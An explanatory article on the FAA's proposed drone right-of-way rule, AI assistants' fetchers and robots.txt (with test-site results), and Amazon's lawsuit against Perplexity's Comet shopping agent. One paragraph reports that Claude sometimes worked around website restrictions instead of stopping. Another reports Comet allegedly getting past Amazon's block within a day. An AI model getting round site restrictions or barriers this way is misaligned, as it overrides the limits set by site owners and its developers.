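Sidewalk robots have to yield to people on foot, and robotaxis have much the same duties as human drivers. But in August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed requiring a low-flying aircraft with a pilot on board to yield to drones over much of the country unless it is broadcasting its position electronically.

The proposal, known as Part 108, covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds that fly beyond their operator's sight, according to AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*. Companies want to use them for deliveries, farming, and inspecting power lines and pipelines. For now, flights beyond the operator's sight require a waiver or exemption.

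The rule is not yet final. On July 10, 2026, the FAA sent a final version to the White House office that reviews regulations, but its contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on December 3, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The latest public text is therefore the one from August 7, 2025, and the older rules remain in force.

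### How pilots decide who goes first

Whenever the weather allows, every pilot must watch for other aircraft and avoid them, whatever equipment those aircraft carry. Pilots call this duty "see and avoid." Right-of-way rules mostly give priority to the aircraft that is harder to manoeuvre. A balloon has priority over a glider, and a glider has priority over an airplane. When two airplanes converge, the one on the right has priority. A pilot with priority must still keep watching.

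By this standard, most drones should yield. Many can stop in mid-air or change direction more abruptly than almost any other aircraft, as the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA (AOPA, 2025). The rules already require small drones to yield to all other aircraft, and they normally require someone to keep the drone in sight.

Once a drone flies out of its operator's sight, the operator can no longer watch for other aircraft near it. Either the drone has to carry sensors that find other aircraft, which the industry calls "detect and avoid," or the other aircraft have to broadcast their position. The FAA's proposal relies on broadcasts in most places.

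### When a drone would yield

Under the proposed rule, a drone would have to yield to any aircraft that is broadcasting its position or is arriving at or departing from an airport or heliport. The aircraft could broadcast using ADS-B Out, a transmitter many aircraft already carry that sends their position, altitude and velocity, or a simpler "electronic conspicuity" device, which could be portable. While yielding, the drone could pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft only at a safe distance. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop dusters, reproduces this main provision in its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025).

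The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for more comments, lists two more places where drones would have no priority: Class B and C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports, and the airspace above the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone would have "presumptive right-of-way" over an aircraft that was not broadcasting its position.

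A separate rule would apply in "shielded areas", the strips within 50 feet of power lines, railroad tracks, bridges and pipelines. A drone could fly there with the infrastructure owner's permission and would not have to yield to anyone. But a companion amendment to the general flight rules would still give a broadcasting aircraft priority over the drone there. NAAA pointed out that neither side would then be expected to yield, which is the combination that ends in a crash in the go-or-yield game. The FAA could remove the conflict by adding shielded areas to one provision or deleting them from the other.

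### A drone and a crop duster

Suppose a small delivery drone is crossing farmland at 300 feet, far from any airport, town or power line. A crop duster without a position transmitter finishes a spraying pass about 15 feet above the ground and climbs to turn around, which puts it on course to collide with the drone. Some aircraft can climb as high as 1,000 feet during this turn.

Under the existing rules, the drone must yield to the crewed aircraft. The drone's operator would have needed a waiver to fly it out of sight, which normally requires satisfying the FAA that the flight can be conducted safely. The crewed aircraft's pilot must also keep watch, but is not solely responsible for avoiding a collision.

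Under the proposed rule, the crop duster's pilot must yield to the drone, which receives no signal from the aircraft and flies on. At a typical 145 miles per hour, a crop duster travels half a mile in 12.5 seconds, the average person's reaction time according to a 2016 FAA circular that has since been replaced. The pilot would have to spot the drone from at least that far away while climbing out of a field and looking for wires. NAAA, citing a 2017 study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, puts the chance of spotting a drone in time at that speed at less than 10% for a large drone and near zero for a small one.

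| Situation | Existing rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Crop duster not broadcasting, open farmland | Drone yields | Crop duster yields |
| Crop duster broadcasting, open farmland | Drone yields | Drone yields |
| Crop duster not broadcasting, taking off from an airport | Drone yields | Drone yields |
| Crop duster not broadcasting, drone within 50 feet of a power line | Drone yields | Crop duster yields |
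| Crop duster broadcasting, drone within 50 feet of a power line | Drone yields | The two provisions conflict |

A right-of-way rule prevents crashes when both sides can see what determines who must yield. In the first row, the crop duster's pilot cannot see the drone and the drone cannot detect the crop duster. Changing who has priority therefore does little to alter what happens in those 12.5 seconds, but it does change what each side has to do beforehand. The existing rules put pressure on the drone company to find a way to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, while the proposal puts pressure on the pilot to buy a transmitter.

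The proposal would also forbid drone flights that create a collision hazard with an occupied aircraft. NAAA asks how an operator could comply without detecting the aircraft. After a crash, the operator could cite its right-of-way and the pilot could cite this ban.

### The case for priority by broadcast

Drone companies mainly argue that detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position is expensive. According to AVweb's *Guest Blog*, an opinion piece written from the drone side, the most effective small radars cost about $20,000 each and weigh more than a kilogram. Carrying one leaves a delivery drone with less capacity for packages. A receiver for broadcast positions is light and cheap, works in the dark and in bad weather, and is already on most commercial drones, according to the piece.

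Broadcasting also makes an aircraft easier for everyone else to avoid. Aviation Week's *Viewpoint*, which supports the change, stresses that equipment would remain optional for crewed aircraft below 400 feet. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flights below 500 feet, but decided against it because of cost and burden. Conditional priority puts milder pressure on pilots, who can still fly legally without the device. Their choice is constrained, however, because flying without it gives them a duty that is nearly impossible to perform.

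The cost argument matters less if drones rarely meet aircraft that don't broadcast their position, and the FAA thinks such encounters are uncommon outside the busiest airspace. It calls an encounter with a crewed aircraft close to infrastructure a "remote possibility." The FAA's proposal drew on a 2022 advisory committee, which argued that the small short-term risk of collisions was worth accepting because drones would eventually take over dangerous low-altitude jobs from pilots.

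The data the committee used to argue that crewed aircraft rarely fly this low largely missed the aircraft that would lose priority. Some of it came from air traffic radar, which does not effectively cover flights below 500 feet, and some came from ADS-B at a time when only about 10% of crop dusters had transmitters. A later University of North Dakota study, sponsored by an FAA research program, found that spraying aircraft regularly fly within 25 feet of power lines, well inside the proposed shielded areas.

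The National Agricultural Aviation Association estimates that crop dusters fly 24.4 million miles a year over cropland, at an average height of 38 feet. Most of that flying is far below a delivery drone at 300 feet. Crop dusters would cross paths with delivery drones mainly when turning or traveling between fields. They would meet drones that spray crops or inspect power lines more often.

### What pilots object to

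More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right-of-way. AOPA mainly objects that the FAA would base priority on equipment instead of manoeuvrability, which would sometimes put a drone ahead of an aircraft with people on board. AOPA would allow a few exceptions, such as for a highly visible drone hovering at an inspection site, because a passing pilot could more reasonably go around it.

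Some aircraft cannot use standard transmitters because they have no electrical system. AOPA counts at least 17,000 of them in the United States. A portable, battery-powered device could help many of these aircraft, and AOPA says pilots of gliders, hot air balloons and ultralights have been asking for one for years.

But pilots could not yet buy the portable device that the proposal describes. NAAA's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), a second submission sent when the FAA reopened the question, says that NAAA knew of no fully compliant model on sale. NAAA expected one within about six months of a standard being approved. If the final rule took effect before then, some pilots would lose priority with no affordable way to keep it.

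Even with a portable device, a larger crop duster sends a much weaker signal toward its nose, the direction that matters most in a head-on encounter. If the device fails in flight, the aircraft moves from the second row of the table to the first, and the drone no longer has to yield. NAAA wants an audible alarm because the pilot may be unable to see the device and would otherwise not know it had failed.

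AOPA also pointed out that the proposal does not explicitly require drones to carry a receiver for the portable devices' signals, which would go directly to nearby aircraft and not to ground stations. A drone that relied on position data relayed from the ground could miss the signal and fail to yield to a pilot who had bought the device and had the right-of-way.

Even when a drone can detect an aircraft, the pilot would not see the drone on a traffic display, because drones operating under Part 108 could not use ADS-B Out to broadcast their positions, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, wants every aircraft, including drones, to be electronically visible, through small portable devices where possible. NAAA reports that drone industry leaders appeared to support equipping all aircraft at a meeting with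 the FAA in January 2026. A pilot who has to yield would then have some way to do so, if the cockpit has a receiver.

AOPA and NAAA also want all drones to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, wherever they fly. The proposal already requires this in Class B and C airspace, so the FAA evidently thinks the technology can work. But some commenters called it prohibitively expensive and unproven even in that airspace. The FAA noted that people who wanted to put more of the burden on drones had offered no solutions to these practical problems.

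The close encounters described here happened while drones were supposed to yield, so they show that the problem exists but not that the older rules solve it. In 2024 agricultural pilots reported five near collisions or conflicts with drones to NASA's aviation safety reporting system. In one, the pilot swerved and struck a wingtip on the ground. In another, the drone's operator apparently could not see the drone and did not move it out of the way. In a National Agricultural Aviation Association survey that year, 16% of the operators who responded said that they or one of their pilots had had an unsafe encounter with a drone.

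### Who pays to be seen

A sidewalk robot must yield to every pedestrian. If cities copied the FAA's proposal, a robot would yield only to pedestrians who carried a beacon, and everyone else would have to keep out of its way. Giving priority only to those who are electronically visible shifts the burden of adapting onto people without the equipment, who in this case were there first. Websites that favour automated clients with signed requests put a similar burden on those that cannot sign.

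Equipping the aircraft may still be cheaper than equipping the drones. At an illustrative price of $1,000 each, portable transmitters for the 17,000 aircraft without electrical systems would cost $17 million, as much as fitting 850 drones with $20,000 radars. Equipping other aircraft that do not broadcast their position would add to the total, but a large drone industry would still spend far more on radar.

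AOPA argues that drone companies should pay for collision avoidance because they are the newcomers. It also wants a subsidy or rebate for pilots who buy portable devices, like the one the FAA offered before it required ADS-B Out in much controlled airspace in 2020. Reliable Robotics, a California company developing large uncrewed aircraft, has also suggested rebates, according to AIN. A fee on drone operators could fund the rebates, so that these companies would pay for the transmitters that let them spend less on radar.

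Even if transmitters were free, some pilots would choose not to carry one, and some devices would fail. It would be safer to keep requiring drones to yield to all crewed aircraft, using broadcasts as an aid, and to require drones to detect aircraft without broadcasts wherever aircraft that do not broadcast regularly fly. This would make some rural drone routes more expensive or delay them. But a drone company can wait to fly a route until its drones can detect the aircraft there, while a crop duster's pilot cannot avoid a drone that is too small to see.

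## robots.txt and agents that fetch pages for a user

Since 1994, websites have relied on automated clients to give their names, much as the FAA's proposal relies on pilots to broadcast their aircraft's position to keep priority over drones. A client is then supposed to follow the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists which clients may fetch which pages. These clients used to be mostly crawlers, which fetch many pages for a search index or, more recently, for training AI models. AI assistants now also fetch single pages to answer a user's question. The companies that run these assistants disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetches.

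### How robots.txt works

Early site owners wanted a way to tell cooperative crawlers from disruptive ones, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) in *Is Misinformation More Open?*. The file remained an informal convention until 2022, when Martijn Koster, who had proposed it, and three co-authors turned it into RFC 9309, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An owner places a plain text file at the top level of the site. A short one might look like this:

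```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
Allow: /members/join
```

In plain words, the five lines mean:

1. The next rule is for GPTBot, the crawler that collects pages for training OpenAI's models.
2. GPTBot should fetch nothing, because every address on the site begins with a slash.
3. The remaining rules are for every client without a group of its own.
4. Those clients should stay away from addresses that begin with /members/.
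5. They may still fetch addresses that begin with /members/join.

Lines 4 and 5 conflict over the sign-up page. Under RFC 9309 the longer matching rule wins, so clients may fetch it.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a client with its own group of rules in robots.txt ignores the group for everyone else. Suppose an owner has asked all clients to stay out of the members' pages, then adds a group asking ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher, to stay out of /drafts/. Under the standard, ChatGPT-User could then fetch the members' pages unless the owner repeats that restriction in the new group.

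If a crawler requests robots.txt and gets a server error, it must treat the whole site as off limits. If it gets "not found" or "forbidden", it may assume that there are no restrictions. A firewall that refuses a crawler the file can therefore, under these rules, give it permission to fetch everything. Anthropic similarly warns site owners that blocking its crawlers' IP addresses stops them from reading the owner's rules.

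RFC 9309 also states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". An ordinary web server sends a page to any client that requests it, including a crawler that ignores robots.txt. This makes the file much weaker than a right-of-way rule on the road, since a driver who ignores priority in the go-or-yield game risks a crash.

The large search companies have mostly complied with robots.txt anyway. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, attribute this to well-enough aligned incentives. A search engine needs pages to index, and site owners want the visitors it sends. Operators who scrape only to collect as much data as possible don't have that incentive and often ignore the file.

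### Signs and locks in US courts

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable, IGN and other publications, sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had ignored its robots.txt files, and argued that this violated section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

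Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* on December 15, 2025. He found that robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. He added that disregarding an instruction is not circumvention, which requires an act comparable to decrypting a work or hacking into a computer.

Ziff Davis had relied on a 2007 case, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*, in which robots.txt did count as an access control. In that case, the file stopped people from viewing a site's archived pages through the Wayback Machine. Whether robots.txt counts as an access control can therefore depend on whether the software that holds the pages enforces it.

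Ziff Davis then tried to add an allegation that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt and later reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment as futile, because the file impedes a bot only if the bot's maker chooses to follow it. In both rulings, Stein assumed for the sake of argument that Ziff Davis's allegations were true, so the rulings don't establish what GPTBot did.

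A technical barrier has fared better in court than robots.txt. Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other tests meant to block automated clients. Reddit alleges that the scraping company SerpApi bypassed SearchGuard to reach Reddit posts, and that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool. A federal court let most of the case proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to pages that anyone could read. The court compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors.

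An owner who wants protection under section 1201 should therefore install something that stops bots rather than rely on a posted request. But ignoring robots.txt could be unlawful on other grounds. Law professor Eric Goldman, in the blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, found only 17 US cases that mention the file and considers its legal force unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court in California held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's contract and trespass claims against Anthropic, and sent the case back to state court. Those claims rest largely on Reddit's user agreement and technical safeguards. Computer access law, which is at issue between Amazon and Perplexity, is another possible ground.

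### Browser or crawler?

OpenAI tells site owners to control GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler, through robots.txt. But it says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its actions. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt to all three, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Perplexity says its own fetcher generally ignores robots.txt for the same reason.

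Anthropic says that three of its bots follow robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions. A site owner who disallows Claude-User keeps Claude from retrieving the site's pages for that purpose. This policy covers Anthropic's crawlers and fetchers, but the company deals separately with the browsers it hosts for Claude to use when carrying out tasks, so disallowing Claude-User may not block those browsers.

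OpenAI's position is fairly strong when, for example, someone asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays. The person could have opened the museum's page in a browser, which would never have checked robots.txt. People already use software that reads pages aloud or translates them, and few would want a museum to decide which of these programs its visitors may use. RFC 9309 sets rules for crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. Techdirt reported that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that, under federal computer access law, a person and not the agent is the one accessing the computer.

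The opposing argument is that an assistant uses the page differently from a browser. A browser shows the person the page, including the museum's advertisements, ticket offers and appeals for donations. An assistant passes the text to a model and gives the person a sentence or two. Few people then visit the site. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Owners therefore largely lose the visitors that gave them a reason to welcome search crawlers.

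Agents can also fetch far more pages than one person would while browsing. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a single question triggered 10 to 40 fetches. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, saw fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grow more than 15-fold on its network during 2025.

Whether robots.txt should apply depends not only on whether a person started the request, but also on how many pages the software then fetches and what happens to them. The software is most like a browser when the person supplies the address, the software fetches that page once, and nobody else gets the copy. It is much less like one when it picks the pages itself or keeps them to answer other people.

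### What the fetchers did on test sites

Chen and colleagues tested how the fetchers behaved between September 15 and November 10, 2026. They ran two websites, one behind Cloudflare and one connected directly to the internet, and recorded every request. Each test page contained codes that a model could not guess, and each page's address included a tag for the service being tested. A correct code in an answer showed that the service had read the page, and the tag showed which service had requested it, regardless of the name the fetcher gave.

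The team sent questions through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. It also typed questions into ten consumer apps: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat, Qwen, Meta AI, Perplexity and Copilot. Google's API often failed to read the test pages, so the main comparison covers the other three APIs.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the fetcher gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Safari or Chrome on a Mac |
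| Requests for robots.txt | None seen | Yes, about once an hour | None that the team could attribute |
| Typical page requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after "unavailable, retry in ten seconds" | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7, overlapping |
| Requests after "too many requests, retry in ten seconds" | 1 | 1 | 5–7, overlapping |
| Used one customer's copy to answer another | In every trial | In every trial | In every trial |
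| How long answers could stay out of date | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more |

#### Who asks for the file

Claude-User requested robots.txt in the second before its first page request and again after 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule may take about an hour to reach it. ChatGPT-User never requested the file. Of the ten apps tested, one requested robots.txt before fetching a page and five did not. The results for Claude and Meta AI were unclear, and the remaining two apps fetched no page.

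Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt, based on whether their fetchers requested the file. The test could not show whether the fetchers would obey a ban, because the file on both test sites allowed every crawler to fetch everything. For OpenAI the evidence is still fairly strong, because a fetcher can hardly follow rules it hasn't read, and the conclusion agrees with the company's own documentation. ChatGPT-User could in principle use a copy of the file that another OpenAI crawler had collected, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it does.

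The evidence on xAI is weaker. Its fetcher looks like an ordinary browser, and the team could not tag requests for robots.txt, so they could not have recognized one from xAI. The evidence on Anthropic is also incomplete, because Claude-User read the file but was never tested on a page that the file forbade. Repeating the experiment with one forbidden page would settle all three cases.

#### A fetcher that looks like a browser

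A site owner who wants to block xAI's fetcher would struggle to identify its requests. The 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks, while OpenAI's came from one network and Anthropic's from two. Of the 100 xAI requests the team checked by hand, 62 came from internet or phone providers and 38 from hosting companies. xAI does not name the fetcher or state a position on robots.txt in its documentation.

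The fetcher also wasted requests. It sent four to seven for a page that did not exist, and it followed 57 to 77 redirects in an endless chain. OpenAI's fetcher stopped after one redirect and Anthropic's after nine.

#### Ten seconds' wait

An overloaded web server can signal a client to yield by attaching a Retry-After header to its refusal, giving the number of seconds to wait. Chen and colleagues set the wait to ten seconds, once with a "service unavailable" error and once with a "too many requests" error.

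No service waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI's fetcher retried the unavailable page before the time was up, which is the clearest case of ignoring the request to wait, but it did not retry after a "too many requests" response. Anthropic's fetcher did not retry in either case, which left the user without the page but put less load on the server than waiting and retrying would have. xAI's fetcher sent its usual batch of overlapping requests, so the test could not distinguish retries from the rest. Clients are not required to follow Retry-After, and the team could confirm only that its sites sent the header, not that each fetcher received it.

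#### One fetch, many readers

To test whether services share fetched pages between accounts, the team had one account ask for a code on a new page, then had a second account ask for a different code on the same page. If the second answer was correct and the website had received no new request, the service must have used the copy it fetched for the first account.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs reused a previously fetched page in every completed trial. Google's API fetched the page again each time in the few tests the team could run. Among eight apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat always shared pages between separate logins, and Grok did so in two of three trials. Gemini reused a page only for the same login, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI always fetched it again. The team also tested whether personalized links could leak one customer's page to another, and found no leak.

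Website owners can mark a page "no-store", which means caches should not keep a copy. OpenAI and xAI ignored this marking. Anthropic also ignored it until mid-October, when it began fetching a new copy of such pages each time from the test sites. But on public websites, it still answered most questions about such pages from old copies.

These results weaken OpenAI's comparison with a browser. A browser keeps copies of pages for its own user, but ChatGPT also uses its copies to answer other customers, which is closer to what a search engine does. Sharing copies spares the website some work. If 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about the same page within half an hour, the server may have to send it only once. But the owner then shows nobody an advertisement and sees only one visit, so they can't tell how many people the page has served.

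A workable rule would exempt a fetcher from robots.txt when a person has supplied the address and the company uses the copy only for that person. Otherwise, the fetcher would have to follow the file. OpenAI could then either check robots.txt or stop sharing copies, which would mean more requests to popular pages.

### How often bots comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Internet Measurement Conference, 2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues studied how bots reacted to changes in the file. They tracked 130 bots that identified themselves, and many anonymous ones, over 40 days in their institution's web logs. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

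This pattern makes sense for a rule that nobody enforces. A bot's operator loses little by obeying a mild restriction but gets nothing it came for if it obeys a complete ban, so compliance is weakest where the owner objects most. Such studies are weakened by their reliance on the names bots give, because any client can claim to be a well-known bot or, like xAI's fetcher, pass as a browser. Impostors make a company's record look worse than it is, and a company's own disguised bots make it look better.

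TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, has more recent figures for user-triggered fetchers. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers on European sites reached pages the owners had disallowed, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it in robots.txt. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and it counts every such request as a bypass even if the bot's operator never promised to follow robots.txt. Still, the ChatGPT-User figure is evidence of fetching despite a ban, which the test sites could not provide.

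A company's model may break restrictions that the company has promised to follow. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had sometimes worked around restrictions on websites instead of stopping. Engineers can make a simple fetcher check robots.txt before every request, but a model that controls a browser or writes its own code can look for another way to reach a blocked page. Its developers therefore also have to train it to stop.

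Whether a site's owner objects depends heavily on the kind of site. The figures below come from specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, and Mehri and colleagues.

| Websites | What the count covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 668,523 in the HTTP Archive's September 2026 sample | Rules for AI crawlers | 13% |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt | A full ban on at least one AI crawler | 60% |
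| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt | A full ban on at least one AI crawler | 9% |
| 569 startups, October 2026 | A block on at least one AI training crawler | 3% |
| The same startups | A block on at least one user-triggered fetcher | 1% |

Only 23% of the reputable news sites had a ban in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of them now disallow ChatGPT-User specifically. Among the startups, 93 robots.txt files had a group for ChatGPT-User, but only one of those groups blocked it. News publishers lose readers and advertising when an assistant answers from their articles, while a young software company wants assistants to describe its product.

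### Preferences about use

A website owner may let a search engine fetch a page but object to the page being used to train a model. Gary Illyes of Google, a co-author of the robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, said in October 2026 that the standard covers crawling and not how anyone uses the content, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes*. Companies have responded to this limit by giving their crawlers a different name for each purpose. An owner who wants to refuse all training therefore has to know every crawler's name and keep the list up to date.

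The IETF's AI Preferences (aipref) working group is drafting a general signal to fill this gap. It would let site owners state once whether AI companies may train on their content. Cloudflare already has its own version, a Content-Signal line in robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI training and "AI input", which means using a page to answer a question. Mehri and colleagues found such a line on 26 of the 569 startup sites (4.6%).

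On October 30, 2026, Anthropic began to recognize a "no AI training" signal based on the IETF's work, and it is gradually extending this to its services. A rule that names ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, overrides the general signal. A site owner who once allowed ClaudeBot by name and now wants to refuse all training must therefore change both the ClaudeBot rule and the general signal.

A training preference doesn't cover an assistant that looks up the museum's opening hours, because the assistant only reads the page to answer a question. The AI input preference does cover this use, though it is only a request, like everything else in robots.txt. It could also cover a stored copy of the page that a company uses for its next customer.

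Some people object to the project itself. Tori Noble argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that some companies are trying to build their business models into IETF standards. Journalists, researchers, archivists and comparison-shopping services also depend on automated access. A signal limited to training would not affect most of their work, but a broad preference against automated use could discourage it along with fetching by AI companies.

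### Permission manifests

Neither robots.txt nor a preference signal covers an agent that clicks buttons, fills in forms or posts messages. Marro and colleagues propose a separate file for these actions, agent-permissions.json, which they call a permission manifest. A travel site, for example, might use it to let an assistant check seats but require a person to approve the booking.

The manifest can hold four kinds of entry. The first records basic information such as the version and author. The second sets rules for parts of a page. It can forbid agents to click a button, require a person to confirm before they follow a link, or limit them to pressing "Post" ten times an hour. The third gives instructions in ordinary language, such as that an agent creating an account must add "_bot" to the username, or that it may send direct messages only to administrators. The fourth points agents to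 an API, which lets them get the same result without using pages designed for people.

| File or signal | What an owner can express |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which clients may fetch which addresses |
| AI preference signals | What companies may do with the content afterwards |
| llms.txt | Which pages are most useful to a language model |
| agent-permissions.json | What an agent may click or submit, how often, and when a person must confirm |

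Of these, only the manifest directly addresses how an agent should behave once it is on a site. An hourly cap on posting leaves room for other users, and the "_bot" suffix shows them that they are dealing with a machine.

Some entries would be easier to follow than others. A program can count clicks to stay under a cap of ten an hour, but a model has to interpret an instruction written in ordinary language, and two models may interpret it differently. The cap would also have to apply to each user or company, not each copy of an agent, because programs are easy to copy.

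Marro and colleagues expect the manifest to appeal mainly to sites that earn money by selling goods or providing information and services. Sites that depend on advertising have less reason to welcome any agent. There seem to be no figures yet on how many websites have published a manifest or how many agents read one. Compliance would be voluntary, as with robots.txt, but a site owner could block only the agents that break the rules.

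### From requests to blocks

Many website owners are blocking bots rather than waiting for better signals. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and agents, but not search crawlers, from pages with ads on websites new to its network, according to Search Engine Journal. Such a block stops the bots it recognizes even if they ignore robots.txt. After the SearchGuard ruling, it may also have more legal weight than a line in robots.txt.

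But a site can block a client only if it can recognize it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers outright, and that such blocks relied only on the name the client gave. A crawler using a browser's name would have received the page. Blocks based on names keep out Claude-User and ChatGPT-User, which identify themselves, but let through a fetcher like xAI's. Unless site owners can verify who is asking, for example through signed requests, these blocks give companies a reason to disguise their agents.

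## Amazon v. Perplexity and the right to send an agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can, when asked, compare products on Amazon and place an order from inside the user's account. Amazon forbids this without its permission, and told Perplexity so before Comet's release. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to label Comet's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Without a label, the requests look much like those of a customer using an ordinary browser.

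The customer has agreed to the assistant's visit, but Amazon has not. Whose permission counts depends partly on who is considered the visitor, and US courts have so far given two different answers.

### How the dispute began

The companies had clashed before Comet existed. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon traced the problem in its complaint to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers could have had trouble returning products bought this way. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

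Amazon detected Comet in August 2025 and put up a technical barrier on August 19. The complaint alleges that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the barrier within 24 hours. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* adds that a Perplexity executive allegedly denied that Comet was "agentic," although Perplexity marketed it that way. Amazon sued on November 4. Perplexity had already rejected Amazon's claims and accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

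The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorisation or went beyond it,
- obtained information from a protected computer as a result, and
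- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The trial court accepted Amazon's evidence of loss. The appeal turned on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

### How Comet's assistant shops

The assistant works in a loop:

1. The user asks it to find or buy something on Amazon.com.
2. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
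4. Perplexity's servers send back the next step, such as clicking a button.
5. The assistant carries out that step in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity therefore receives pictures of the user's account pages and steers the assistant through the shop, but Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer. The appeals judges found the clearest description of this arrangement in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined in support of Perplexity. The judges considered the brief's description consistent with both companies' descriptions of their systems, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026).

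### An injunction that never took effect

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. To get the order, Amazon had to show that it would probably win the case. Chesney thought the question was close but found that Amazon probably would win, because Perplexity had permission from its users but not from Amazon.

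Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. That court paused the injunction before it could take effect on March 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

When the judges heard the case in June, they asked whether the agents or their users accessed the site. Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity," which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

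### The ruling of August 4

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Judge Milan Smith's opinion concluded that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser did. The court also concluded that Perplexity did not access them indirectly by using the assistant as a tool, holding that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

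The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith wrote that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, treats this as the reason the claim fails. But the assistant's status as a tool only rules out holding the assistant itself responsible, and both the user and Perplexity direct it. The route of the data does favour Perplexity, because the data passes through the user's computer on its way to and from Amazon.

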